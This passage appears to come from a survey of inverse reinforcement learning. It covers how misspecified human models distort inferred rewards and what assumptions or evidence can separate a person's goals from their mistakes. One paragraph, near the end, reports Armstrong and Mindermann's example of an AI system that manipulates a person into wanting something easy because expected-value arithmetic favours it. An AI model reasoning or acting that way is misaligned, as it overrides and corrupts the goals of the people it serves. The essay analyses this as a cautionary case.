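The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the bounds. The first experiments used three 8 × 4 grids with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew the reward function except for the value of the goal, which could be anything from 1 to 4.

Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they headed for the distant goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed that people had neither bias. In all three grids, small differences between the person's policy and the assumed one produced small errors in the inferred value of the goal, and these errors grew less than proportionally as the difference increased.

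They then used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, in which the observer had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. They repeated each test on 10 separate samples of 10,000 observed actions. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of the sideways thrusters or were still learning to fly. Small errors in the human model again led to small errors in the inferred position.

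In the test with real people, 10 volunteers played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a program to imitate all 10 players together and used it as the person whose goal they would infer. Their human model began as a near-optimal pilot, and they mixed in increasing amounts of the imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of the imitation rose, and there was no sign that a small remaining error could ruin the result.

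This test is easier than most real applications because only one number was unknown and the human model improved by moving straight towards the correct answer. In practice, researchers usually correct a human model one bias at a time. If two biases partly cancel, correcting only one can make both the model's predictions and the inferred goals less accurate.

The 2026 study of road crossing and overtaking by Kim, Jeong and colleagues used richer reward functions, and changing the assumed foresight moderately changed the inferred rewards. But nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell from the study how large the error was under either model.

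### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to errors in the human model, while Hong and colleagues are optimistic. Their theorems are compatible because they address different questions.

| | Guarantees for all reward functions | Bound for a few parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | all of them, unless stated otherwise | those that the parameters can describe |
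| If several fit equally well | every one of them counts | assumed not to happen |
| Size of an error | how differently the reward functions rank policies | squared distance between parameters |
| Effect of a slightly wrong discount factor | can be very large | shrinks to zero with the mistake |

Most of the disagreement about discount factors comes from differences in which reward functions were considered possible. In the market example, the harmful alternative had rewards of 89 and −98. An observer in the grid experiments could not have inferred anything similar, because only the value of the goal was unknown.

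The discount factor still matters when the reward function is restricted. In the biscuit example, assuming that doing nothing is worth 0 leaves exactly one reward function for each discount factor. A small error in the discount factor changes that reward function more when the person is more patient. If the observer assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9, the reward for shopping changes from −0.79 to −0.63. If the observer assumes 0.99 instead of 0.98, it changes from −8.1 to −17.2.

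The two ways of measuring errors also give different answers when a person is nearly indifferent. Someone who prefers the snack by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of evenings, while someone who prefers the fruit by 0.01 takes the snack on 49.75%. These two people have almost the same parameters, so Hong and colleagues would count confusing them as a tiny error. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because the rankings are opposite. They prove that, for this reason, no human model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward function is robust to small changes in the observed policy.

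The measure used by Hong and colleagues is more sensible for someone stocking a kitchen, since buying the wrong food lowers the person's reward by only 0.01 an evening. It is misleading in other cases. For example, multiplying every reward by 100 makes the squared distance very large without changing the best plan. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference between reward functions can also have large consequences in some environments. They measure distances between parameters because they don't know where somebody will use the inferred reward function.

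*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also criticises Hong and colleagues' other assumptions, because a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice and they don't establish that log-concavity usually holds. These criticisms are fair, and they limit the positive result to problems where the observer already knows most of the reward function. That may be realistic for a robot that has to locate a landing pad, but it is much less realistic for a system that has to learn what somebody wants from life.

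### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied reward inference with a range of biases from behavioural psychology. According to Hong and colleagues, the study found that an observer who correctly models the kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer the reward function better from that person's behaviour than from an optimal person's.

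In the kitchen example, an optimal person who prefers the snack takes it every evening, whether they prefer it by 0.1 or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it on 52% of evenings if they prefer it by 0.1 and 95% if they prefer it by 3, so an observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they lapse.

Systematic mistakes can be informative too. In the lunch example from Evans and colleagues, if a planner who doesn't discount walks past the donut shop to the café, an observer learns only that the planner prefers the café. Alice sets out for the café but gives in to the donuts on the way. If the observer knows that she is naive and how steeply she discounts, they can also infer roughly how much more she values the café.

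The benefit depends on the right model. An observer who assumed that Alice acted optimally would conclude from the same walk that she preferred the donuts. Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that wrong human models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that these errors shrink as the models improve.

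## Assumptions and evidence that can separate the two

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model of how a person decides is accurate, so the observer has to add an assumption or evidence other than choices. The assumption can be about how people decide or what they want, and the evidence can be, for example, what people say they believe. Each addition rules out only some of the explanations that fit the behaviour.

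### Charity

Philosophers met a similar problem in the study of language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how somebody could work out what a stranger's sentences mean without knowing the language. Whether the stranger accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the stranger believes, so different combinations of meaning and belief can explain the same response. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and then works out the meanings. David Lewis (1974), in a paper with the same title, applied charity to desires as well. His interpreter attributes to a person the beliefs and desires that someone with their evidence and upbringing ought to have, and tries to make their behaviour rational given those beliefs and desires.

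The counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning is to assume that people are roughly rational and want roughly normal things. This rules out the reversed pair and the indifferent model.

The parts of the principle of charity can conflict. The walker who avoids the loose dog may believe there is a 10% chance of a bite and count it as a loss of 100, or believe there is a 50% chance and count it as a loss of 20. Charity about beliefs favours the first explanation if the dog bites one evening in ten, but charity about desires favours the second if most people would count a bite as a loss of 20. Too much charity about choices leads back to the greedy pair. For example, an observer who assumes that the person with the nearer snack drawer is choosing well will mistake a habit for a preference.

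Armstrong and Mindermann consider deriving the model of how a person decides instead of assuming it. Many biases may be the best use of a brain's limited computing power in the environment where people evolved, so an observer with a theory of those limits could predict which mistakes to expect. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach would also assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

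### One human model for several tasks

Reddy and colleagues learned how people decide in some tasks and applied the result to others, as did Shah and colleagues in the version of their method that uses known rewards. This works if people decide in the same way in both sets of tasks.

Suppose Alice, who gave in to the donuts on her way to the café, values money in proportion to the amount and is indifferent between £100 now and £150 one step later. Under hyperbolic discounting, 150/(1 + k) = 100, so k = 0.5. If the same k applies to lunch, her walk implies that she values the café between 1.4 and 2 times as much as the donuts. If her k for food is 1, the correct range is 1.5 to 3. A step is a day in the money task and part of a short walk in the lunch task, so it isn't obvious that k should be the same in both.

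If a person decides the same way in every task, an observer can measure how they decide in a task with known rewards and apply the result to the others. Without such a task, doubling every reward and halving β still leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, and the reversed pair, in which the person tries to minimise the negated rewards, still fits every task.

### Rational expectations

Rawat and Rust describe economists' estimation methods as attempts to recover the discount factor, the reward function and the person's beliefs about the dynamics from a policy. Under the assumption of rational expectations, those beliefs match the real probabilities, so the observer can estimate them from data and only has to recover the discount factor and the reward function from the policy.

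In the dog example, this assumption sets the believed risk at 10%, so a bite must count as a loss of 100. It does not determine the discount factor, the noise or potential shaping. If the walker actually believes the risk is 50%, the observer overestimates the loss fivefold and sees no reason to tell the walker the true risk. The assumption is most plausible where people get frequent feedback.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, work out how much depends on it. In their model, people don't know exactly how good each option is and can pay for more information. The probability of choosing option j is then

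P(j) = P⁰(j) exp(v_j/λ) / Σ_l P⁰(l) exp(v_l/λ),

where v_j is the option's actual value, λ is the cost of information, and P⁰(j) is the average probability of choosing j across all the situations the person thinks possible. For the snack and the fruit, the logarithm of the odds is

ln( P⁰(snack) / P⁰(fruit) ) + ΔR/λ.

This has the same form as Xing's formula with a default, and here the default comes from the person's expectations. If someone expects the snack to be better on most evenings, so that P⁰(snack) is 80%, they will take it 80% of the time even when the two options are equally good.

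Kristensen and Zhu show that an observer can identify a great deal if the person's expectations are correct and the observer knows this. If the expectations may be wrong, the observer can still identify how observed differences between situations affect values, given enough variation in those differences. The observer can also identify the expectations themselves if nothing relevant is hidden. When people differ in unobserved ways, identifying their expectations requires assuming that those expectations aren't too far from the truth.

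### Anchor actions

An observer can also assume that some rewards are known, instead of restricting the human model. One way is to choose an anchor action, whose reward the observer knows in every state. This action is usually doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Economists have long used this assumption, and Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) brought it to inverse reinforcement learning in *Deep PQR*.

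Let a₀ be the anchor action and g(s) its known reward. For an entropy-regularised person with noise scale σ,

V(s) = g(s) − σ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a₀) V(s').

Everything in this equation except V is known or assumed, and the equation has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Once the observer has V, the reward for every other action follows. An anchor action therefore removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, provided the person's beliefs, patience and noise are given. In the biscuit cupboard examples, the anchor action was doing nothing, with its reward set to zero.

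A small error in the anchor can cause a large error in other rewards. In the cupboard example with γ = 0.9 and correct beliefs, the reward for shopping came out at −0.79. Suppose leaving the biscuits alone takes some willpower and really has a reward of −0.1. The value of a full cupboard is then lower by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and the reward for shopping becomes 0.11. The two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, so the best plan in the current kitchen is the same under both. But the error matters to somebody deciding whether to arrange deliveries, because shopping is a chore under one and a mild pleasure under the other. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) lists the biases from such assumptions among the problems common to models of forward-looking agents.

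The observer also needs two options whose rewards differ by a known amount, because an anchor at zero doesn't set the unit of reward either. If the difference is 1 and the person picks the better option 73% of the time, β is 1 for that choice.

### When the goal is known: tennis

In competitive sport, the observer knows nearly the whole reward function. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studied how often professional players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. Game theory predicts that a server will mix these directions so that each gives the same chance of winning. If one direction gave a better chance, the server should use it more often, until the receiver learned to expect it.

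Anderson and colleagues used records from the Match Charting Project to test a version of this prediction for whole service games, and rejected it. They also calculated each server's best strategy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game. For most elite servers, this strategy would significantly raise the chance of winning. GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), published by the authors' university, names Roger Federer as a player who could gain just by changing where he serves at different stages of a game.

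If the players' only goal is to win, an unusual goal can't explain the gap, so the explanation must lie in the human model. This assumption let the researchers infer the players' beliefs from their serves, as Rawat and Rust describe.

Even when the goal is known, different combinations of beliefs and noise can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational player, in a game simplified to a single point, serves to the left 60% of the time and to the right 40%. The log odds are about 0.4, which equals β times the believed advantage of serving left. This fits a player with β = 4 who believes that serving left raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but also one with β = 8 who believes that it raises it by 5.

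The method also fails if players want something besides winning. A player who enjoys hitting aces, or who is protecting a sore shoulder, would look like one with false beliefs. There is also some dispute about how far play departs from the theory. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely. Both studies may be right, since one tested win rates and the other tested complete strategies for a service game, but a small departure from the theory is weaker evidence of a false belief than a large one.

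### Exclusion restrictions

Outside sport, economists often look for a variable that affects one part of the explanation but not the other. The assumption that it has no effect on the other part is called an exclusion restriction.

Suppose the walker has used one street for years, so the observer assumes the walker knows that its dog bites one evening in ten. Roadworks change the length of the detour from week to week, and the walker takes it whenever it counts as a loss of less than 10. A bite must therefore count as a loss of 10/0.1 = 100. On an unfamiliar street with another dog, the same walker takes any detour that counts as a loss of less than 30. If a bite is equally bad on both streets, the walker must believe that the second dog bites 30% of the time, and the observer can check whether this is true.

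The inference assumes that the walker's beliefs are correct on the familiar street, and that the street affects beliefs but not the loss from a bite. If the second dog is much bigger and its bite is three times as bad, the walker believes the risk is 10% there too. An observer who missed this difference would wrongly tell the walker to worry less.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) use the same reasoning in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, which studies how McDonald's and Burger King chose locations in the United Kingdom. The locations of a rival's existing outlets affect a chain's beliefs about where the rival will open next. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that these locations don't directly affect the chain's own profits once the rival's current decisions are taken into account. They also assume that a chain's beliefs are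 correct in places close to the rival's existing outlets. Behaviour in those places then shows how much competition reduces profits, which makes it possible to infer what the chains believe about places further away.

They found significant evidence of biased beliefs. Assuming that all beliefs were correct made the estimated effect of competition much too small. For example, suppose a rival's arrival would cost a chain 10 and has a probability of 50%, but the chain thinks the probability is only 20%. The chain acts as if it expected to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2. An economist who assumes the chain knows the true probability concludes that a rival would cost it only 2/0.5 = 4.

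Kristensen and Zhu report that An and colleagues (2021) used exclusion restrictions to recover both preferences and beliefs when people have false beliefs about how the world changes. Kristensen and Zhu's own general results show that an observer can learn very little with no exclusion restrictions and little known structure.

### Measuring patience

Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that a variable that changes future rewards but not current ones may not be enough to identify the discount factor, which measures how patient people are. Each such exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but the equation can have more than one solution. This makes the discount factor harder to identify than many economists had assumed.

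Suppose that on some evenings the only open shop has biscuits in stock, which the person can eat the next evening. On other evenings the only open shop takes orders, and the biscuits arrive a day later. The trip has the same value in both cases, staying at home is worth 0, and nothing that happens after the biscuits arrive matters. When the biscuits arrive, the person leaves them alone 25% of the time. With β = 1, having the biscuits available is then worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

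Let r be the reward for the trip. The logarithm of the odds of going is r + 1.39γ for the shop with stock and r + 1.39γ² for the shop that takes orders. If the person goes on 60% of evenings in the first case and 55% in the second, subtracting one from the other gives

1.39 γ(1 − γ) = 0.20.

The equation has two solutions, γ ≈ 0.82 and γ ≈ 0.18. An extra day's wait makes little difference to a patient person, who hardly minds waiting, or to a very impatient one, who already doesn't care much about biscuits that arrive tomorrow. The trip is a chore worth −0.73 for the patient person and a mild pleasure worth 0.16 for the impatient one. Abbring and Daljord prove that the number of solutions is finite, so another restriction may be enough to choose between them. If ordering is duller than shopping, the equation treats the difference as impatience.

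*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao et al., 2024) gets extra information from people who share a reward function but differ in how far ahead they plan. Its algorithms look for one reward function, and a discount factor for each person, that together reproduce everyone's behaviour.

The two housemates show how this assumption can help and how it can mislead. Suppose the snack is worth 2 more than the fruit tonight, the fruit brings a later health benefit h, and β = 1 for both. Ana takes the snack on 80% of evenings, so her weight on the future times h is 0.61. Ben takes it on 10%, so his weight times h is 4.2. If h is the same for both, Ben gives the future 6.8 times as much weight as Ana does. Since nobody's weight exceeds 1, h is at least 4.2. That is more than the snack's advantage of 2, so the fruit is better for both of them when the future counts in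 full. Ana's choices alone could not have shown this. But if Ben cares more about his health than Ana does, h differs between them, and the observer has judged Ana's choices by Ben's values.

### Asking people, and telling them things

Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they expect. The walker's answer would separate beliefs from rewards directly by showing whether a bite counts as a loss of 100 or of 20, provided that the walker acts on the stated belief. Paying people for accurate answers encourages honesty, but, like a bet on the dog, it works only if money is worth the same to them whichever answer turns out to be right.

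People don't always describe their own decisions accurately. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players all said they would aim at the same places on first and second serves. Where their serves landed further inside the court than their stated aim, the average sideways gap was 0.37 metres on first serves and 0.56 metres on second serves. The players may have kept the same aim and hit the ball differently, as an observer who trusts their answers would conclude, or they may have become more cautious without noticing, as an observer who relies on the serves would infer.

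Another approach is to change what people know and see whether their behaviour changes, as in Duraj's example of publishing the success rates of two groups of applicants. Robert Jensen did this with schooling in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010). Boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. Jensen gave the real figures to boys at randomly chosen schools, and over the next four years they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than boys at other schools. Boys had therefore been leaving school partly because of a false belief.

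In the kitchen, the observer could put the sugar content on the snack's packet. If the person then takes the snack on 30% of evenings instead of 80%, the logarithm of the odds falls from 1.39 to −0.85, so the false belief had been adding 2.2 to the snack's appeal. Habits and short-sightedness may still affect the person's choices after the label is added. The calculation also assumes that the label changed only the person's beliefs. If it also made them feel watched, the 2.2 includes the effect of embarrassment.

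### Response times

The time people take to decide can help separate noise from preference. Let X be how much better the snack seems than the fruit at the moment of choice. X varies from evening to evening, and its average is the person's real preference, ΔR. The Boltzmann model specifies how X varies. Without that assumption, choices alone don't show even which option the person prefers. For example, if X is 1 on 80% of evenings and −5 on the rest, the person usually takes the snack, but the average is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which favours the fruit.

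Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, assume instead that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. The choices that a person makes within t seconds are then the ones where X is above some threshold z or below −z. Suppose that, for every t, the person makes at least as many snack choices as fruit choices within t seconds. It follows that

P(X > z) ≥ P(X < −z) for every z above 0.

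The average of X is the integral of the difference between these two probabilities over all such z, so it can't be negative. The person therefore likes the snack at least as much as the fruit, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example with −5, the fruit choices would be the fastest, so the condition fails and the observer can't draw a conclusion from the 80%.

A more detailed model of deciding also gives the strength of the preference. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations of a fixed size, until it reaches a barrier at distance a in favour of one option or the other. The rate reflects how strongly the person prefers the option, and the distance reflects how cautious they are. The model gives

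P(snack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) and average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av).

The choices determine the product av, as they determine β ΔR in the Boltzmann model, but the average decision time also depends on the ratio a/v. If two people each choose the snack 80% of the time, av is 0.69 for both. An average time of 0.87 then implies a = 1 and v = 0.69, while an average time of 3.46 implies a = 2 and v = 0.35, so the slower person is more cautious and has a preference half as strong.

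Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a simplified drift-diffusion model to preference learning in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. They found that response times help most on questions where people have strong preferences, because almost everyone gives the same answer and the choices contain little information about how strong the preference is. In simulations based on three real datasets, their method learned preferences faster than one that used only choices.

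Response times separate caution from the rate at which evidence builds up. But that rate may be the person's attention multiplied by the difference in reward, and response times can't separate those two factors. Habits are a bigger problem because someone who reaches into the nearer drawer without thinking does so very quickly, and under both methods, that speed would count as evidence that they love the snack inside.

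### Pointing out what the robot is unsure about

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, in which a robot asks for a second batch of demonstrations, deals with the trade-off between attention and preference one feature at a time. Its example is a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the model, a route's probability depends on

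Σ β_i θ_i φ_i,

where φ_i is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention they paid to it. If either θ_i or β_i is zero, the demonstrations look the same.

The robot looks for features that vary much more between demonstrations than in simulations of someone who cares about them, and names these features in its request. The reward calculation uses a high β for the named feature and a low β for the rest in the second batch of demonstrations, which follows the request, and does the reverse for the first batch. If the named feature still varies widely after the person has been told to think about it, the robot can conclude that they don't care about it.

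In a test of this with a real robot arm, twelve people each gave demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after hearing which feature the robot's estimate was uncertain about. The learned reward function improved by 0.021 in the third condition, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst routes, and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two (p < 0.001).

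Most of that advantage came from the assumed values of β. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations after an explanation as equally attentive, the reward function got worse by 0.017. When they applied the special β values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The explanations still changed what people did. People who received them mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

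The study also left out indifference to the laptop, which is half of the ambiguity, because the researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered. In practice, asking people to think about the laptop might lead them to keep further away from it than they want, and the robot would then overestimate how much they care. The researchers suggest first asking people whether a feature matters to them.

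### Watching somebody learn

People often make mistakes because they are new to something, and they make fewer with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from the whole learning process, including the early mistakes. That depends on how the person learns.

One possible assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks to zero. An observer can then identify a good option by guessing that the person's latest choice is best. If rewards are between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. But the observer can't learn anything else in general. Someone who takes the snack every evening from the start has no regret whether the snack is worth 1 and the fruit 0 or the two are worth the same.

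Boltzmann-rational learners reveal more. They choose according to their current estimates of the rewards, and the paper assumes that these estimates converge on the true rewards and that the observer knows β. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and calculates

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln share of a − average of ln share over all options),

up to an added constant. Early mistakes wash out. If somebody chooses at random for 50 evenings and then takes the snack 80% of the time, the overall share after 1,000 evenings is 78.5%, which gives a preference of 1.30 instead of 1.39. The paper proves that if the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of evenings, the observer's average error also shrinks to zero. Options that the person rarely chooses take longest to estimate. When choices have later consequences, the same method gives the value of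 each action in each state. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, similar guarantees for other measures of error.

These results separate beginners' mistakes from goals on the assumption that experience brings people closer to what they want, but it doesn't always. A person who gradually forms a habit of reaching into the nearer drawer produces the same record as one who gradually discovers that they like snacks. The results also don't separate β from the rewards, because β is assumed.

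### Normative assumptions

Several of these methods depend on judging that some choices count for more than others, such as experienced choices over early ones or informed choices over uninformed ones. These judgements are normative assumptions in the sense used by Armstrong and Mindermann, who hope that the rest can be inferred from a few minimal assumptions of this kind and enough data.

An appendix to their paper sketches one approach, using the two programs that could produce the poker player's call. The normative assumption is that her goal is whatever her decision rule aims for, given her own estimates.

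This requires knowing what the quantities in the program stand for, a question philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. One of the programs calculates a number from how her opponent plays and calls if it is below a half. The number is low when he plays confidently. The same calculation can be read in two ways. If the number represents her chance of winning, she calls because she expects to lose. If it represents the chance that he has a strong hand, she takes his confidence for a bluff and calls because she expects to win.

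Asking people which of their own choices were mistakes seems easier. Suppose the person in the kitchen took the snack on 80 of 100 evenings and the fruit on the other 20, and later says that 30 of the snacks were slips and that they had wanted the fruit. They then wanted each on 50 evenings, so they have no overall preference. This conclusion required no restriction on β or on beliefs.

If asked the next morning, however, the same person might call 50 of the snacks slips, which would mean they wanted the fruit on 70 evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann object to using such self-assessments because they depend on the person's history and on how someone presents the question, and because people are partly blind to their own biases.

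A more basic objection is that answering a question is also behaviour. The observer can treat the question as part of the state and the answer as an action, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem then applies to the enlarged policy. The person may call a snack a mistake because they regret it, because they are ashamed of it, or because they want to please whoever is asking. Each explanation pairs a goal with a model of how people answer questions, and the answers to further questions would need the same kind of interpretation.

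The objection shows that people's judgements can't replace normative assumptions, but those judgements are still useful. An observer who assumes that people are usually sincere and aware of their own mistakes can apply that one assumption to thousands of choices, instead of making a separate assumption about each kind of food. People already make this assumption when they believe what their friends say they want.

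A normative assumption that is almost certainly right about what a person wants can still lead to bad decisions because of how a system uses it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that can manipulate a person into wanting something else. The system assigns 99% probability to the person's present goals being what they really want, and 1% to it being whatever they pursue after the manipulation. Leaving them alone is worth 10. Manipulating them into pursuing something very easy to get is worth 100 if the new wants count and 9.5 if they don't. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, so the system manipulates them.

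| Remedy | What it separates | What it leaves open | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity: people are roughly rational and want normal things | goals from their exact opposites | which beliefs or desires are unusual | habits look like goals |
| Same human model in every task | goals from a way of deciding measured elsewhere | the unit of reward and the sign reversal | a measurement from one task distorts another |
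| Rational expectations | rewards from beliefs | patience, noise, potential shaping | fears look like strong dislikes |
| Anchor action | the true reward function from its potential-shaped versions | beliefs, patience, noise | small errors grow, especially for patient people |
| Known goal | beliefs from goals | beliefs from noise | other goals look like false beliefs |
| Exclusion restriction on rewards, with some beliefs known | beliefs from rewards | noise, unless assumed | a difference in rewards looks like a false belief |
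| Exclusion restriction for patience | patience from current rewards | sometimes several discount factors | a dull task looks like impatience |
| Shared rewards, different patience | relative patience from rewards | the exact level of patience | one person's values overrule another's |
| Stated beliefs | beliefs from rewards | noise and habits | mistaken answers distort the rewards |
| New information | false beliefs from preferences | habits and short-sightedness | other effects of the message look like beliefs |
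| Response times | caution from strength of preference | attention from strength of preference | quick habits look like strong preferences |
| Targeted explanations | inattention from indifference | the exact level of attention | people exaggerate what the robot mentions |
| Watching somebody learn | beginners' mistakes from goals | β and lasting mistakes | a growing habit looks like a discovered taste |
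| People's own judgements of their mistakes | slips from intended choices | why people answer as they do | shame or politeness looks like a goal |

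## What can be decided while the split stays unknown

An observer often has to act before they can tell a person's goals from their mistakes. If every pair of human model and reward function that fits the behaviour leads to the same choice, the observer can make that choice without knowing which pair is right.

### When the policy is enough

Predicting what a person will do in familiar conditions requires only the policy. A shop that supplies the person in the kitchen can plan for a snack on 80% of evenings, whether the person likes snacks, is wrong about the sugar or eats them out of habit. A machine that only has to imitate the person can copy the same percentages.

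Copying behaviour stops working when actions start to have different consequences. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers on a closed test track. A car that imitates them can do well on the track, but on city streets it needs a reward function to plan with. Many reward functions fit the driving on the track, so Hao and colleagues pick one by fixing the average reward in each state in advance. They then estimate the rewards and the values of actions in the new environment together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in estimating the rewards. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment were consistent with this analysis. If the averages fixed in advance are wrong, however, better estimation can't correct them.

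Judging whether people would be better off also takes more than a prediction of what they would do. Rawat and Rust describe a Danish study which found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could increase revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. The first two effects depend only on what people would do, but the third also depends on what they want and which of their choices are mistakes.

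### Predictions that hold for every reward function

If the observer knows the human model and only the reward function is ambiguous, some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Economists call such predictions identified.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) use the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward function, as if the person never looked ahead. They prove that, for an entropy-regularised person, this reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two plans, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

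This works because the reward functions that fit the behaviour differ only by potential shaping, which changes the value of every plan from the same starting state by the same amount. That amount cancels when the observer compares two such plans.

The biscuit cupboard is a numerical example of this. The person shops on 70% of the evenings when the cupboard is empty and eats the biscuits on 75% of the evenings when it is full, with γ = 0.9 and correct beliefs. If the reward for doing nothing is 0, then starting from an empty cupboard, always shopping and always eating has a value of 8.80, and always doing nothing has a value of 0. If the rewards are instead the logarithms of the choice probabilities, the values are −3.24 and −12.04 respectively. The difference is 8.80 in both cases.

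The same reasoning applies when a person loses an option and adapts. The table shows how often the person would go shopping after various changes, under two reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well. In one, doing nothing is worth 0 and shopping is a chore. In the other, leaving the biscuits alone is worth −0.1 and shopping is a mild pleasure.

| Change | Shopping is worth −0.79 | Shopping is worth 0.11 |
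|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| The person can no longer eat the biscuits | 12% | 12% |
| A payment adds 0.5 to the reward for each trip | 75% | 75% |
| A closer shop halves whatever the trip is worth | 74% | 69% |
| The shop delivers, so the cupboard always fills up | 31% | 53% |

Predictions are identified when an option is removed or a known amount is added to a reward. They aren't identified when the dynamics change or when a reward changes by a percentage, because the effect of a percentage change depends on how large the reward was and whether it was positive.

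*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the conditions under which an observer can predict behaviour after almost any change to a model of this kind. Earlier work had covered added payments and new dynamics, and this paper adds percentage changes in payoffs and changes in the available options. An observer can check the conditions using only data on how states change, and sometimes without any data.

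One example is a government subsidy that pays a percentage of firms' costs of entering a market. To estimate a model of when firms enter and leave, economists usually assume that one kind of cost or income is zero. If they wrongly set firms' fixed costs to zero, staying in the market looks very profitable, so the estimated entry cost has to be high to explain why more firms don't enter. The estimated scrap value, which a firm receives when it leaves, has to be high too. The model then predicts that a subsidy will make firms enter and leave repeatedly, which exaggerates the subsidy's effect. If economists wrongly set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost is too low or even negative, and the predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

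Kalouptsidi and colleagues also re-examined a model of how American farmers use their land. The original study had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero, and they rejected that assumption using data on land prices. The original and corrected models predict the same change in land use after a lasting change in the returns from crops, because this prediction is identified. For a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause, the two models predict changes in opposite directions.

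Restricting the form of the reward function can make more predictions identified, provided the restrictions are correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a prediction about welfare is identified only if the prediction about behaviour is, and sometimes not even then.

All these results assume that the model of how the person decides is known. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known and set the noise scale to 1. The 12% in the table would be the same at any noise scale, because it depends only on rewards relative to the noise. However, the prediction changes with γ. If γ is 0.5, the same original behaviour implies that the person likes the trip itself and would still go shopping on 50% of evenings after losing the chance to eat the biscuits. An observer who is unsure of γ therefore can't predict even the effect of removing an option.

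When a prediction isn't identified, the observer can still report the range of possible answers. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to calculate such ranges for behaviour and for average effects on welfare. If the outcome is a single number, the possible values form an interval.

### Choosing the smallest worst case

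A range of answers doesn't yet tell anyone what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule for this. Each piece of evidence about the person restricts the reward functions that could be the true one, and those that satisfy every restriction form the feasible set F. A task consists of a set of options x and a loss L(R,x), which is what choosing x would cost if R were the true reward function. The rule is to choose the x that minimises

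max L(R,x) over all R in F.

Methods that return a single reward function from F don't show how large the loss could be from acting on it if another member of F is the true one. The robust rule gives the minimised worst-case loss, which Lazzati and Metelli call the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. If this value is too high, the observer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

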